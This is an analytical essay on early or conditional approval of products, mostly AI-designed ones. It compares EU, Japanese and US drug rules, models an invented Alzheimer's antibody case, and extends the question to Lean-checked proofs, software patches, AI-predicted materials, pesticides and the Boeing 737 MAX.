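The European Union introduced conditional marketing authorisation in 2006. A drug qualifies if it addresses an unmet medical need, its benefits appear to outweigh its risks, the company can probably supply the missing data, and the benefit of having the drug now exceeds the risk from the gaps in the data. The approval lasts one year. At least six months before it expires, the company must apply for renewal and report on the required studies. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* counts 89 such approvals by the end of 2023, almost half of them granted in the preceding four years.

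In *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*, Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues followed the 71 conditional approvals granted by November 2022 for products other than vaccines. Of these, 33 had become standard approvals, after a median of 3.0 years and an average of 4.0. Three had been withdrawn while still conditional, but only one of them, for the soft tissue cancer drug Lartruvo, because the drug didn't work. A small randomized trial had suggested that Lartruvo prolonged life, but a trial of 509 patients found no benefit. The company reported that result in January 2019, and in April the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended revoking the approval. Removal can therefore be quick when a large randomized trial has a clear result.

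Manellari and colleagues are too generous in taking the small number of withdrawals as a sign that regulators judged the drugs well. About half of the 71 drugs were still conditionally approved, and those with unfinished trials could still fail. Caprelsa, for a thyroid cancer, took more than ten years to gain standard approval after repeated postponements. Regulators renewed the conditional approval of Translarna, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, more than seven times. The European Commission refused to renew it in March 2025, over ten years after the first approval.

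Recent cancer drugs have a similar record. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 of 26 drugs still had only conditional approval in March 2025, ten had converted to full approval and two had left the market. The estimated median time to conversion or withdrawal was 4.5 years. Regulators had originally set a final deadline more than five years after approval for nine of the drugs, so some of the delay was planned.

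These totals can hide failures because they count drugs rather than uses. Rucaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, is among the ten conversions, even though its confirmatory trial found no survival advantage over chemotherapy and regulators removed the use they had first approved. The drug stayed on the market for a different use, as maintenance treatment after chemotherapy.

Yearly renewal makes officials review every drug, but it seldom forces a decision. They judge whether the benefits still appear to outweigh the risks, and without new data from the company, last year's answer usually stands. Manellari and colleagues propose replacing some yearly renewals with two-year ones from the third year and monitoring the trials more closely. This would save paperwork, but it would make formal decisions less frequent just when a delay becomes suspicious.

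European health systems provide a second check, because they decide separately whether to pay. *Do conditional marketing authorisations actually accelerate patient access* (2026) found that conditional drugs waited a median of 523 days for public funding in Italy, compared with 455 for standard ones. In Spain the figures were 691 and 534. Payers' caution therefore cancels some of the time that early approval saves, but they usually agree to pay before the proof arrives. Spain paid for 22 of the 26 cancer drugs, after a median of 2.4 years.

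### Japan's expiry date

Japan went further in November 2014, when a new law took effect for regenerative products, which include cell therapies, engineered tissue and gene therapies. Regulators can approve such a product once early studies suggest it is safe and likely to work. The approval lasts up to seven years, and the company must apply again with better evidence before it expires. Public health insurance covers the product in the meantime.

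HeartSheet was one of the first products approved in this way, in September 2015. Doctors grew sheets of cells from a patient's own thigh muscle and laid them on the failing heart. The evidence was a study of seven patients with no comparison group. Regulators gave HeartSheet's maker, Terumo, five years to confirm the benefit and later extended this to eight. In July 2024 a government panel concluded that the new data didn't show HeartSheet worked, and Terumo gave up the product.

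In March 2019, Japan gave a five-year approval to Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries. Its maker, AnGes, couldn't reproduce the earlier results in patients treated after approval. In June 2024 the company withdrew its application for full approval, and the product left the market. By then, Japan had released four products under the scheme, and none had gained full approval.

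The expiry date took both products off the market without a long legal fight, which had been difficult under American law. The companies had to show why sales should continue, whereas the FDA had to show why sales of Makena should stop. But HeartSheet stayed on the market for almost nine years. The studies after approval were also weak tests of whether either product helped patients, because they compared treated patients with others without assigning the groups at random.

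In March 2026 Japan approved two more products on the same terms. Both use induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed so they can become other types of cell. Amchepry replaces lost nerve cells in Parkinson's disease, and ReHeart is a patch of heart muscle cells for heart failure. The main studies had seven and eight patients, and neither had a placebo group. Four of the six Parkinson's patients assessed for benefit moved better after treatment, but Parkinson's symptoms often improve on a placebo too. Both products are still in their provisional period, which can last until 2033.

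| | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Drugs for serious diseases | Drugs for serious diseases | Regenerative products only |
| If nobody acts | Approval continues | Approval ends after a year | Approval ends after seven years at most |
| Full approval | About half of 278 by end of 2021 | 33 of 71 by November 2022 | None of the first 4 by mid-2024 |
| Withdrawn or lapsed | 13% | 4% while conditional | 2 of the first 4 |

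In all three places, many products stayed on sale for years without an answer. The rows can't be used to rank the places, because the products differ and many approvals were recent.

### Six conditions for early release

The best-supported condition is that companies enrol the confirmatory trial before sales begin. Among the cancer drugs that Tibau and colleagues studied, those whose trials were already running at approval took about half as long as the others to reach a final decision. Some of that gap may be because companies with better drugs start their trials sooner. Early enrolment should still help, because recruiting is harder once people can get the drug outside the trial. Participants who have already enrolled may also leave to get the drug elsewhere, so the company should promise to give it to the placebo group when the trial ends.

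A single trial can meet the condition. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* describes a design in which a randomized trial's intermediate result supports early approval and its final result supports full approval. The main drawback is that patients wait for enrolment to finish and companies pay for the trial before earning anything. According to *From Signal to Certainty*, a pivotal trial costs a median of $19 million, and one with more than 1,000 participants can cost $77 million. A small company might have to sell a share of the drug to a larger company to pay for the trial.

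When a new drug is in short supply, a lottery can decide who gets it first. The British streptomycin trial used scarcity this way in the 1940s. If 20,000 people apply for 10,000 places, researchers can compare the winners with those still waiting until supply catches up. If 10% of the waiting group move into a nursing home within a year, a comparison of this size could reliably detect a fall to 8.6% among the winners. Because everyone knows who got the drug, researchers would have to rely on events such as deaths and nursing home admissions rather than patients' own ratings. Some people would lose a place that their doctor would have given them, although a separate lottery could give the sickest patients better odds.

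With a fixed expiry date, a delay hurts the company instead of the regulator. Japan's experience suggests that the approval should require a randomized trial and that the expiry date should be based on the trial's timetable, for example one year after the planned result. Regulators could allow one extension if enrolment is complete and only the follow-up remains. A good drug could still lose its approval because its trial ran late. Letting existing patients continue would reduce the harm, but new patients would have to wait.

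Paying less until the proof arrives would give the company a reason to finish testing. In the example of the $400 million drug, if insurers pay enough before the result for the company to earn a fraction f of its full profit, a year of delay earns it f × $400 million. If the drug has a probability p of passing, having the answer a year sooner earns the company p × $400 million on average. Delay is more profitable whenever f is greater than p. If the drug has an even chance of passing, finishing is worthwhile only if the early profit is less than half of the full profit. A company that believes its AI-designed drug has a 90% chance could accept 80% of the full profit and still want a quick answer.

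Insurers could repay the difference after a successful trial, which would help small companies. But if the repayment covered every year of delay, companies could again profit from waiting, so it should shrink after the deadline. The scheme would reduce investment in drugs with uncertain prospects, including some that would have worked. American law would also have to change, because Medicaid must cover almost all approved drugs. Morgan Lewis notes that Medicare and private insurers can already refuse to pay for drugs approved early if they find the evidence insufficient, and that some insurers say they may postpone their own review by six to twelve months.

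A registry of every patient would find harms that trials are too small to detect. If 50,000 people take a drug, a reaction that affects one in 10,000 should appear about five times. Doctors who each see a few patients might never connect those cases. A registry can't replace the trial because, like the HeartSheet data, it lacks random assignment. At an invented $500 per patient, collecting the data for 50,000 people would cost $25 million, but $500 is little compared with the price of most new drugs.

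The last condition is to write down, before approval, which trial result will end sales. Elevidys gained regular approval even though its trial missed its main goal, and the makers of Makena and Pepaxto asked to keep selling to a narrower group of patients after their trials failed. A threshold agreed in advance would prevent such bargaining, but it would sometimes remove a drug that works, which is another reason to make the confirmatory trial larger than usual. A company with a good explanation for the failure could still test that explanation in a new trial, with the drug off the market.

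### One Alzheimer's drug on two timetables

Suppose an AI system has chosen a new target for Alzheimer's disease and designed an antibody against it. The antibody improves a marker in the brain, and a regulator must decide whether to release it on that basis. The assumptions, all invented but loosely based on the existing amyloid drugs, are:

- 50,000 people start treatment each year, and each takes one 18-month course.
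- If the drug works, it delays decline by about five months. A month of delay is worth roughly a quarter of a month in full health, because the patient is ill either way, so the benefit is 0.10 healthy years per patient.
- Whether or not it works, side effects and infusions cost each patient 0.02 healthy years, or about a week. This includes one death per 1,000 patients.
- The trial always gives the right answer, and a failed drug leaves the market immediately.

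Each patient therefore gains 0.08 healthy years on balance if the drug works and loses 0.02 if it doesn't. If the drug doesn't work and the proof takes two years, 100,000 people could take it without benefit, about 100 would die from it, and the health system would waste $3 billion at $30,000 per course. If the proof takes eight years, those figures rise to 400,000 people, about 400 deaths and $12 billion.

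A fair comparison must also include the chance that the drug works and the option of waiting two years for the trial before selling it. If a drug with a 40% chance of working is released now and the proof arrives in two years, the expected gain is 0.4 × 400,000 × 0.08 − 0.6 × 100,000 × 0.02, or 11,600 healthy years. The table shows other cases.

| Chance that the drug works | Wait two years for proof, then sell | Sell now, proof after two years | Sell now, proof after eight years |
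|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 |
| 40% | 9,600 | 11,600 | 8,000 |
| 80% | 19,200 | 25,200 | 24,000 |

At 40%, early release does better than waiting only if the proof takes less than about five years and four months. Quick withdrawal matters as much as a quick trial. If the trial takes two years but the drug stays on sale for another four, as Makena did after its results, the gain falls to 9,200 healthy years, slightly less than waiting would give.

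The bottom row supports people who expect AI to produce very reliable drugs. With an 80% chance of success, early release is clearly better than waiting, and even very late proof does little harm on average. But the regulator must know the chance is 80%. If the developer claims 80% and the true chance is 20%, early release with slow proof gains nothing, while waiting would have gained 4,800 healthy years.

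The results are also sensitive to how much harm the treatment does. If patients lose two weeks of health to it instead of one, then, at a 40% chance, early release with quick proof is no better than waiting, and release with slow proof gains nothing. A brain marker provides almost no information about this harm, so the regulator would need a reasonably large safety study before release, however good the marker looked.

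### If AI produces ten times as many

Suppose a regulator now grants 20 early approvals a year, and each drug needs a confirmatory trial with 630 patients, the average Phase 3 enrolment given in *From Signal to Certainty*. Those trials need 12,600 participants a year. If AI raises the number of early approvals to 200 a year but trial sites can still handle only 12,600 participants, 20 trials start each year and the other 180 drugs join a queue. After five years, 900 drugs would be waiting, enough to fill the trial sites for 45 years.

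Who bears the shortage depends on the rules. Under the old American system, the untested drugs would stay on sale indefinitely. With a seven-year expiry date, most would lapse before anyone learned whether they worked. If companies had to enrol the trial's patients before selling a drug, only 20 drugs a year would go on sale and the other 180 would wait. That would protect patients from untested drugs, but if 80% of the waiting drugs worked, it would also make patients wait for many effective ones.

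In that case, a regulator could test a random sample of 20 to check the claimed success rate, and release the rest with a registry and an expiry date. But at an 80% success rate, about 36 of the other 180 drugs would be useless, and the regulator wouldn't know which. Sampling is therefore reasonable only for drugs with a well-established prior and mild side effects. A drug like the Alzheimer's antibody, with a new target and some deadly side effects, should stay in the queue.

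Better drugs would shorten the queue, because larger effects need smaller trials. If the average effect doubled, each trial would need a quarter as many patients, and the same sites could test 80 drugs a year. Testing all 200 would require effects about 3.2 times as large. Companies could also share comparison groups. Ten two-group trials for the same disease, with 315 patients in each group, need 6,300 people, while one trial with ten treatment groups and a shared comparison group needs 3,465. Neither change would help much in detecting rare harms.

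Reviewers would be overloaded too. If each early approval stayed open for four years, the FDA would receive about 1,600 progress reports a year instead of 160, and a European-style system would need 800 yearly renewals instead of 80. Contested withdrawals take even more work, and the FDA has completed only three. If a quarter of each year's 200 drugs failed and one company in ten fought the decision, the agency would face five new cases every year. Expiry dates and agreed failure thresholds become more valuable as the number of early approvals grows, because they end an approval without a long hearing.

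Funding the trials would be easier than training hospital staff and recruiting patients, which would take longer. At the median cost of $19 million each, 200 trials would cost $3.8 billion a year, less than Medicare and Medicaid were spending annually on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

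## Judging AI-designed products outside medicine

Drugs are slow to prove because nobody can find out whether one helps without giving it to patients and waiting. Other products are easier to check, and some do harm that is harder to reverse. Amodei names energy and materials science alongside medicine as fields where regulators could hold up AI's benefits, and expects the problem to look different in each. Four questions help to show how much of the experience with drugs applies to another product:

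- How cheaply can someone check the product before anyone uses it?
- How soon does a failure show?
- Can people undo the harm?
- Have the people exposed to the risk agreed to it?

A new drug is slow and expensive to test, and doctors can easily mistake its harm for the disease getting worse, as they did with flecainide. Patients can stop taking a pill but can't reverse a gene therapy. They at least choose the treatment, although many don't know what its approval was based on.

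### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is far easier to check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof precisely enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used Lean to verify the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents designed the formal proof, but people chose the theorem.

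The formalization exposed many small errors in the published proof, as well as 34 problems that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in the proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, identifies an issue in a published argument for this theorem and proves the theorem by another route. The AI-written version has therefore passed a stricter test than the human one did. Someone judging the proof doesn't need to know how often Axiom's agents make mistakes, because Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a wrong step, whoever wrote it.

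People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's standard symbol for the natural numbers includes zero, so someone who uses it to write the theorem accidentally makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well formed, though nobody could prove it.

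The definitions relevant to the classification take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no larger family. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the agents proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have left a real group off the list and made the theorem false. Specialists could also read the definitions, which is a much smaller job than reading 43 million lines.

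The gap between a paper and its Lean code can be wider than this. Xena also covers a large set of mathematics papers that OpenAI released. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in around 38 of those cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

The checking program can also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of numbers. The proof was false and passed only because of a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers say they released a fix an hour after someone reported the bug (account reposted by forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). A second, independent checker didn't have the same bug, but a malicious proof could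 exploit different bugs in both, according to a release note from Lean (2026). Mathematicians can run more checkers on the same proof, which takes only computer time.

Relaxing evidence standards would bring no benefit here, because the full check takes days at most and can be done without exposing anyone to an unproven product.

### Software repairs

Waiting is much more dangerous when the product is a fix for a software flaw that attackers can exploit. AI systems have become good at finding such flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the number of recorded flaws was running more than 46% above the forecast for the year, because of AI-assisted discovery and changes in how people report flaws.

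The most serious case came on 21 October, when the developers of PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, released an emergency repair for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reported that attackers were already using them. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) attributes the discovery to OpenAI's technology and describes governments and companies taking their websites offline. In this case, AI helped choose the target by finding what needed repair. A website owner would want the same tests of the repair whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

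Hurried repairs can cause damage. On 17 November an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after the PHP repairs. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft, Apple, a large bank and the US aviation regulator also had outages that month, but the government and several of the companies said there was no evidence of a link between them. Clayton's remark is weak evidence about one outage, though the danger is well known. Former security officials quoted in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also warned that pressure to repair flaws quickly can cause downtime.

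Programmers reduce the risk in two steps. First they test the repaired program by running the known attack against it and checking that it still handles thousands of ordinary tasks correctly. Then they release the repair in stages, starting with a few computers and adding more if those keep working. If something breaks, they stop and restore the old version.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100,000 servers and that one repair in 20 contains a hidden fault that crashes 2% of them. If the company installs every repair everywhere at once, a repair crashes 100 servers on average (5% of 2,000). If it first tries each repair on 200 servers for a day, a faulty one crashes about four of them, and the company has a 98% chance of noticing the fault. But the other servers stay open to attack for that day. If attackers break into 0.1% of unrepaired servers a day, the delay allows about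 100 break-ins, so the two policies harm about the same number of servers. If attackers break into 1% a day, the company should install the repair at once. A break-in is usually worse than a crash, because nobody can take back stolen data, so installing at once becomes the better policy at a break-in rate somewhat below 0.1% a day.

Most software flaws leave time to test a repair. In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws attackers used within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200, even though people published far more flaws. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true figures are higher, but these counts suggest that companies should save emergency repairs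 for the few flaws under attack.

Filtering out attacks can sometimes give a website's owner time to test a repair. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, began filtering out attacks on the PHP flaws the day the repair came out. A filter like this may miss some attacks, but it keeps the site from being fully exposed during a few hours of testing.

Staged release limits the harm from a fault only if a few users get the product first and the fault appears before everyone else gets it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but people had to restart many of the machines by hand, and some airlines took days to recover. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 came partly from a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing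 in the summer. A one-day trial on a few hundred computers wouldn't have caught that defect, just as a short drug trial misses a harm that takes months to appear.

### New materials

When judging a new material, it is easy to confuse the claims that the compound exists, that it is useful, and that it is safe. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 381,000 new stable crystals. "Stable" meant that, by calculation, a crystal wouldn't release energy by breaking down into other known compounds. The AI's design for each crystal was a list of atoms and their positions. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, about 0.2%, but this isn't a success rate because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

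The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the predictions contained scarce radioactive elements, which rules out almost any practical use. Many others were small variations on known compounds.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted materials. AI chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from X-ray patterns. In a paper published alongside GNoME's, the A-Lab's researchers reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues checked the X-ray data by hand and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds.

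The main reason was disorder. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar elements often share positions at random, as the metals in an alloy do. The A-Lab's software had matched the patterns to new, ordered compounds when the powders were more likely known, disordered ones. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory can do. That defence is fair for the robots, which made dozens of compounds with very little help.

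Newer work has had a similar problem. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, an AI system that designs crystals with requested properties. They asked for a material with a certain resistance to being squeezed, and a partner laboratory made one of the designs and measured a value within 20% of the request. Later that year the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that the compound matched one reported in 1972, which was in MatterGen's training data. Finding a compound with roughly the right property was still useful, but the system hadn't invented a new one. Systems built since then may do better, and anyone with a sample and an X-ray machine can check whether a compound matches a known one.

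These mistakes embarrassed researchers and wasted some of their time, but harmed nobody. A specialist can determine within days or weeks whether a compound exists, and can measure many of its useful properties soon afterwards. Safety can take much longer to assess. Asbestos is cheap and resists fire very well, but the cancer it causes in the lining of the lungs usually appears 20 to 50 years after someone breathes it in. An AI system that predicted stability perfectly would not have detected this danger.

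New chemicals also face few evidence requirements that could be relaxed. In the United States, a company must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, but it doesn't have to complete a fixed set of toxicity tests first. Small amounts made for research are exempt. If AI greatly increases the number of new materials in consumer products, the argument for more safety testing is stronger than the argument for less.

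### Pesticides and the missing studies

American pesticide law contains the closest parallel to conditional approval of drugs. Since 1978 the EPA has been able to grant a "conditional registration", which lets a company sell a pesticide before supplying all the required data. *Pesticides* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, explains that the law allows this when a product is nearly identical to one already on sale, is an existing pesticide with a new use, or contains a new active ingredient.

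The first case resembles a biosimilar, because the older product supplies most of the evidence. A new ingredient has to meet stricter conditions. The company must not have had enough time to produce the missing data since the EPA asked for it, and the EPA must judge that the pesticide won't cause unreasonable harm in the meantime and that its use is in the public interest. The company usually gets one to four years to finish the studies.

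An early drug approval usually postpones proof of benefit, while a conditional registration can postpone evidence about harm to people, wildlife or other plants. It therefore matters a great deal whether that evidence is eventually produced.

The GAO found that the EPA couldn't tell from its records which pesticides still had conditions to meet. Its database listed 11,205 of 16,156 pesticides (69%) as conditionally registered, but staff had also used that label for unrelated changes, such as new wording on the packaging, and the software couldn't remove it once a company had met the conditions. Twenty product managers each looked after about 800 pesticides and kept track of missing studies with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory. The GAO had pointed out in 1986 that the EPA lacked a tracking system, and the EPA had said it was developing one.

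Two pesticide cases show how safety studies can go unsubmitted or unreviewed. The EPA conditionally registered the weedkiller foramsulfuron in 2002 and asked for two studies of its effects on other plants by December 2004. The company still hadn't submitted them when the agency reviewed the product in 2012. For the insecticide acetamiprid, the company did submit a honeybee study in 2001, but the EPA discovered about ten years later that nobody had reviewed it.

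EPA officials replied that companies had met 96% of the requirements on time in a sample of 544 registrations, but the GAO couldn't verify the figure, partly because the EPA couldn't find some of the documents. The officials also couldn't recall late data ever leading them to cancel a registration. The original decisions may have been sound, or the EPA may not have looked hard enough to find the bad ones. AgroPages' *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page* (2014) reports that the EPA published a table that year of new ingredients conditionally registered since 2000 and said that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data. EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014), a summary from the following month, describes its response to the GAO's recommendations, including one to track missing studies uniformly until an automated system was ready. The worst fears about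 missing data were therefore probably exaggerated, but for decades the EPA had no reliable way to know that.

The herbicide Imprelis is an example of a product that reached the market with an undetected harm. DuPont designed it, without AI, to kill lawn weeds, and the EPA granted it a conditional registration in August 2010. By the following summer, Norway spruces and white pines near treated lawns were turning brown and dying. The EPA received more than 7,000 reports of damage and ordered DuPont to stop selling the product in August 2011. The damage cost DuPont more than $1 billion. In 2014 the company also paid a penalty of about $1.9 million to settle claims that it had failed to send the EPA reports of possible harm and had sold the product with inadequate warnings.

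The studies still outstanding in 2010 might not have predicted the damage, so the case is better evidence about the limits of testing before sale than about conditional registration itself. Sales ended one year after registration, which was quick by the standards of drug regulation, because a dying tree beside a newly sprayed lawn is easy to notice. Harm to wild bees would be much harder to notice and to trace to one product. Stopping sales didn't bring back the trees, some of which belonged to people who had never chosen the product but had a neighbour or landscaper who sprayed it nearby. DuPont did have to pay for much of the damage, which gives a company a reason for caution that a regulator can't easily supply.

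### The Boeing 737 MAX

Although people designed the Boeing 737 MAX, its history is relevant to any proposal to trust a designer's record. Earlier 737s had flown for decades and become very safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the MAX in 2017 as a new version of the same aircraft, and let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

One part of the MAX was substantially new. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made it more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a misfire and respond within seconds, but the pilots' manual didn't describe MCAS.

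In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the flight-control software MCAS on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis soon after estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

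Test flights alone could not have revealed the danger of the 737 MAX. The plane had made roughly half a million flights when regulators grounded it, so the crash rate was about one in 250,000. By the rule of three, the FAA would have needed about 750,000 flights without a crash to rule out a rate that high. Aviation regulators therefore depend on engineers' analysis of what would happen if each part failed. With MCAS, the FAA relied on Boeing for much of that analysis, and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong.

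Delegating the checks can be reasonable, since a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system. The mistake was to rely on the 737's good record when judging a part that had none. A developer of AI-designed products could lead a regulator to make the same mistake. Fifty good antibodies are little evidence that the developer's first gene therapy will be good too. If the regulator lets the developer decide how much a new product differs from earlier ones, it may not learn of an important difference until the product fails. Amodei takes the FAA as his model for regulating AI systems, but he wants qualified outsiders to do the testing, which would avoid part of this problem.

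### Where early release is easiest to defend

The case for releasing a product before full testing is strongest for a software patch that fixes a flaw attackers are already using. Waiting does immediate harm, most faults appear within hours, and operators can usually restore the old version. These reasons apply however reliable the AI system is. The case is weakest where a failure is rare or slow to appear, can't be undone, and harms people who never agreed to the risk. A strong prior belief that the product is safe could in principle support early release there, but a regulator would struggle to discover that the belief was wrong.

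| Product | Cheap to check before use? | How soon failure shows | Can it be undone? | Do those exposed consent? | Case for early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, except for what the statement means | Usually during the check | Yes, by correcting it | Hardly anyone is at risk | None needed, because the full check is quick |
| Software repair | Mostly, with tests and a small first release | Hours, occasionally months | Usually, but not stolen data | Operators do, their customers rarely | Strongest, if attackers are using the flaw |
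| New material in the laboratory | Yes, by analysing a sample | Days or weeks | Yes | Yes | Strong, and research samples already need no approval |
| New material in consumer products | Usefulness often, long-term safety no | Up to decades | Often not | Rarely | Weak |
| Pesticide | Partly, because effects outdoors are hard to predict | Months to decades | Sales can stop, but dead trees don't recover | Users do, neighbours don't | Weak, except for close copies of known products |
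| Airliner | Partly, by analysis, simulation and test flights | Sometimes after hundreds of thousands of flights | Grounding prevents only further crashes | Passengers know little about the risk | Weakest |
| Drug for a fatal disease | No, it needs a trial | Months to years | A pill can be stopped, a gene therapy can't | Yes, if doctors explain the evidence | Reasonable, if proof is already on the way |
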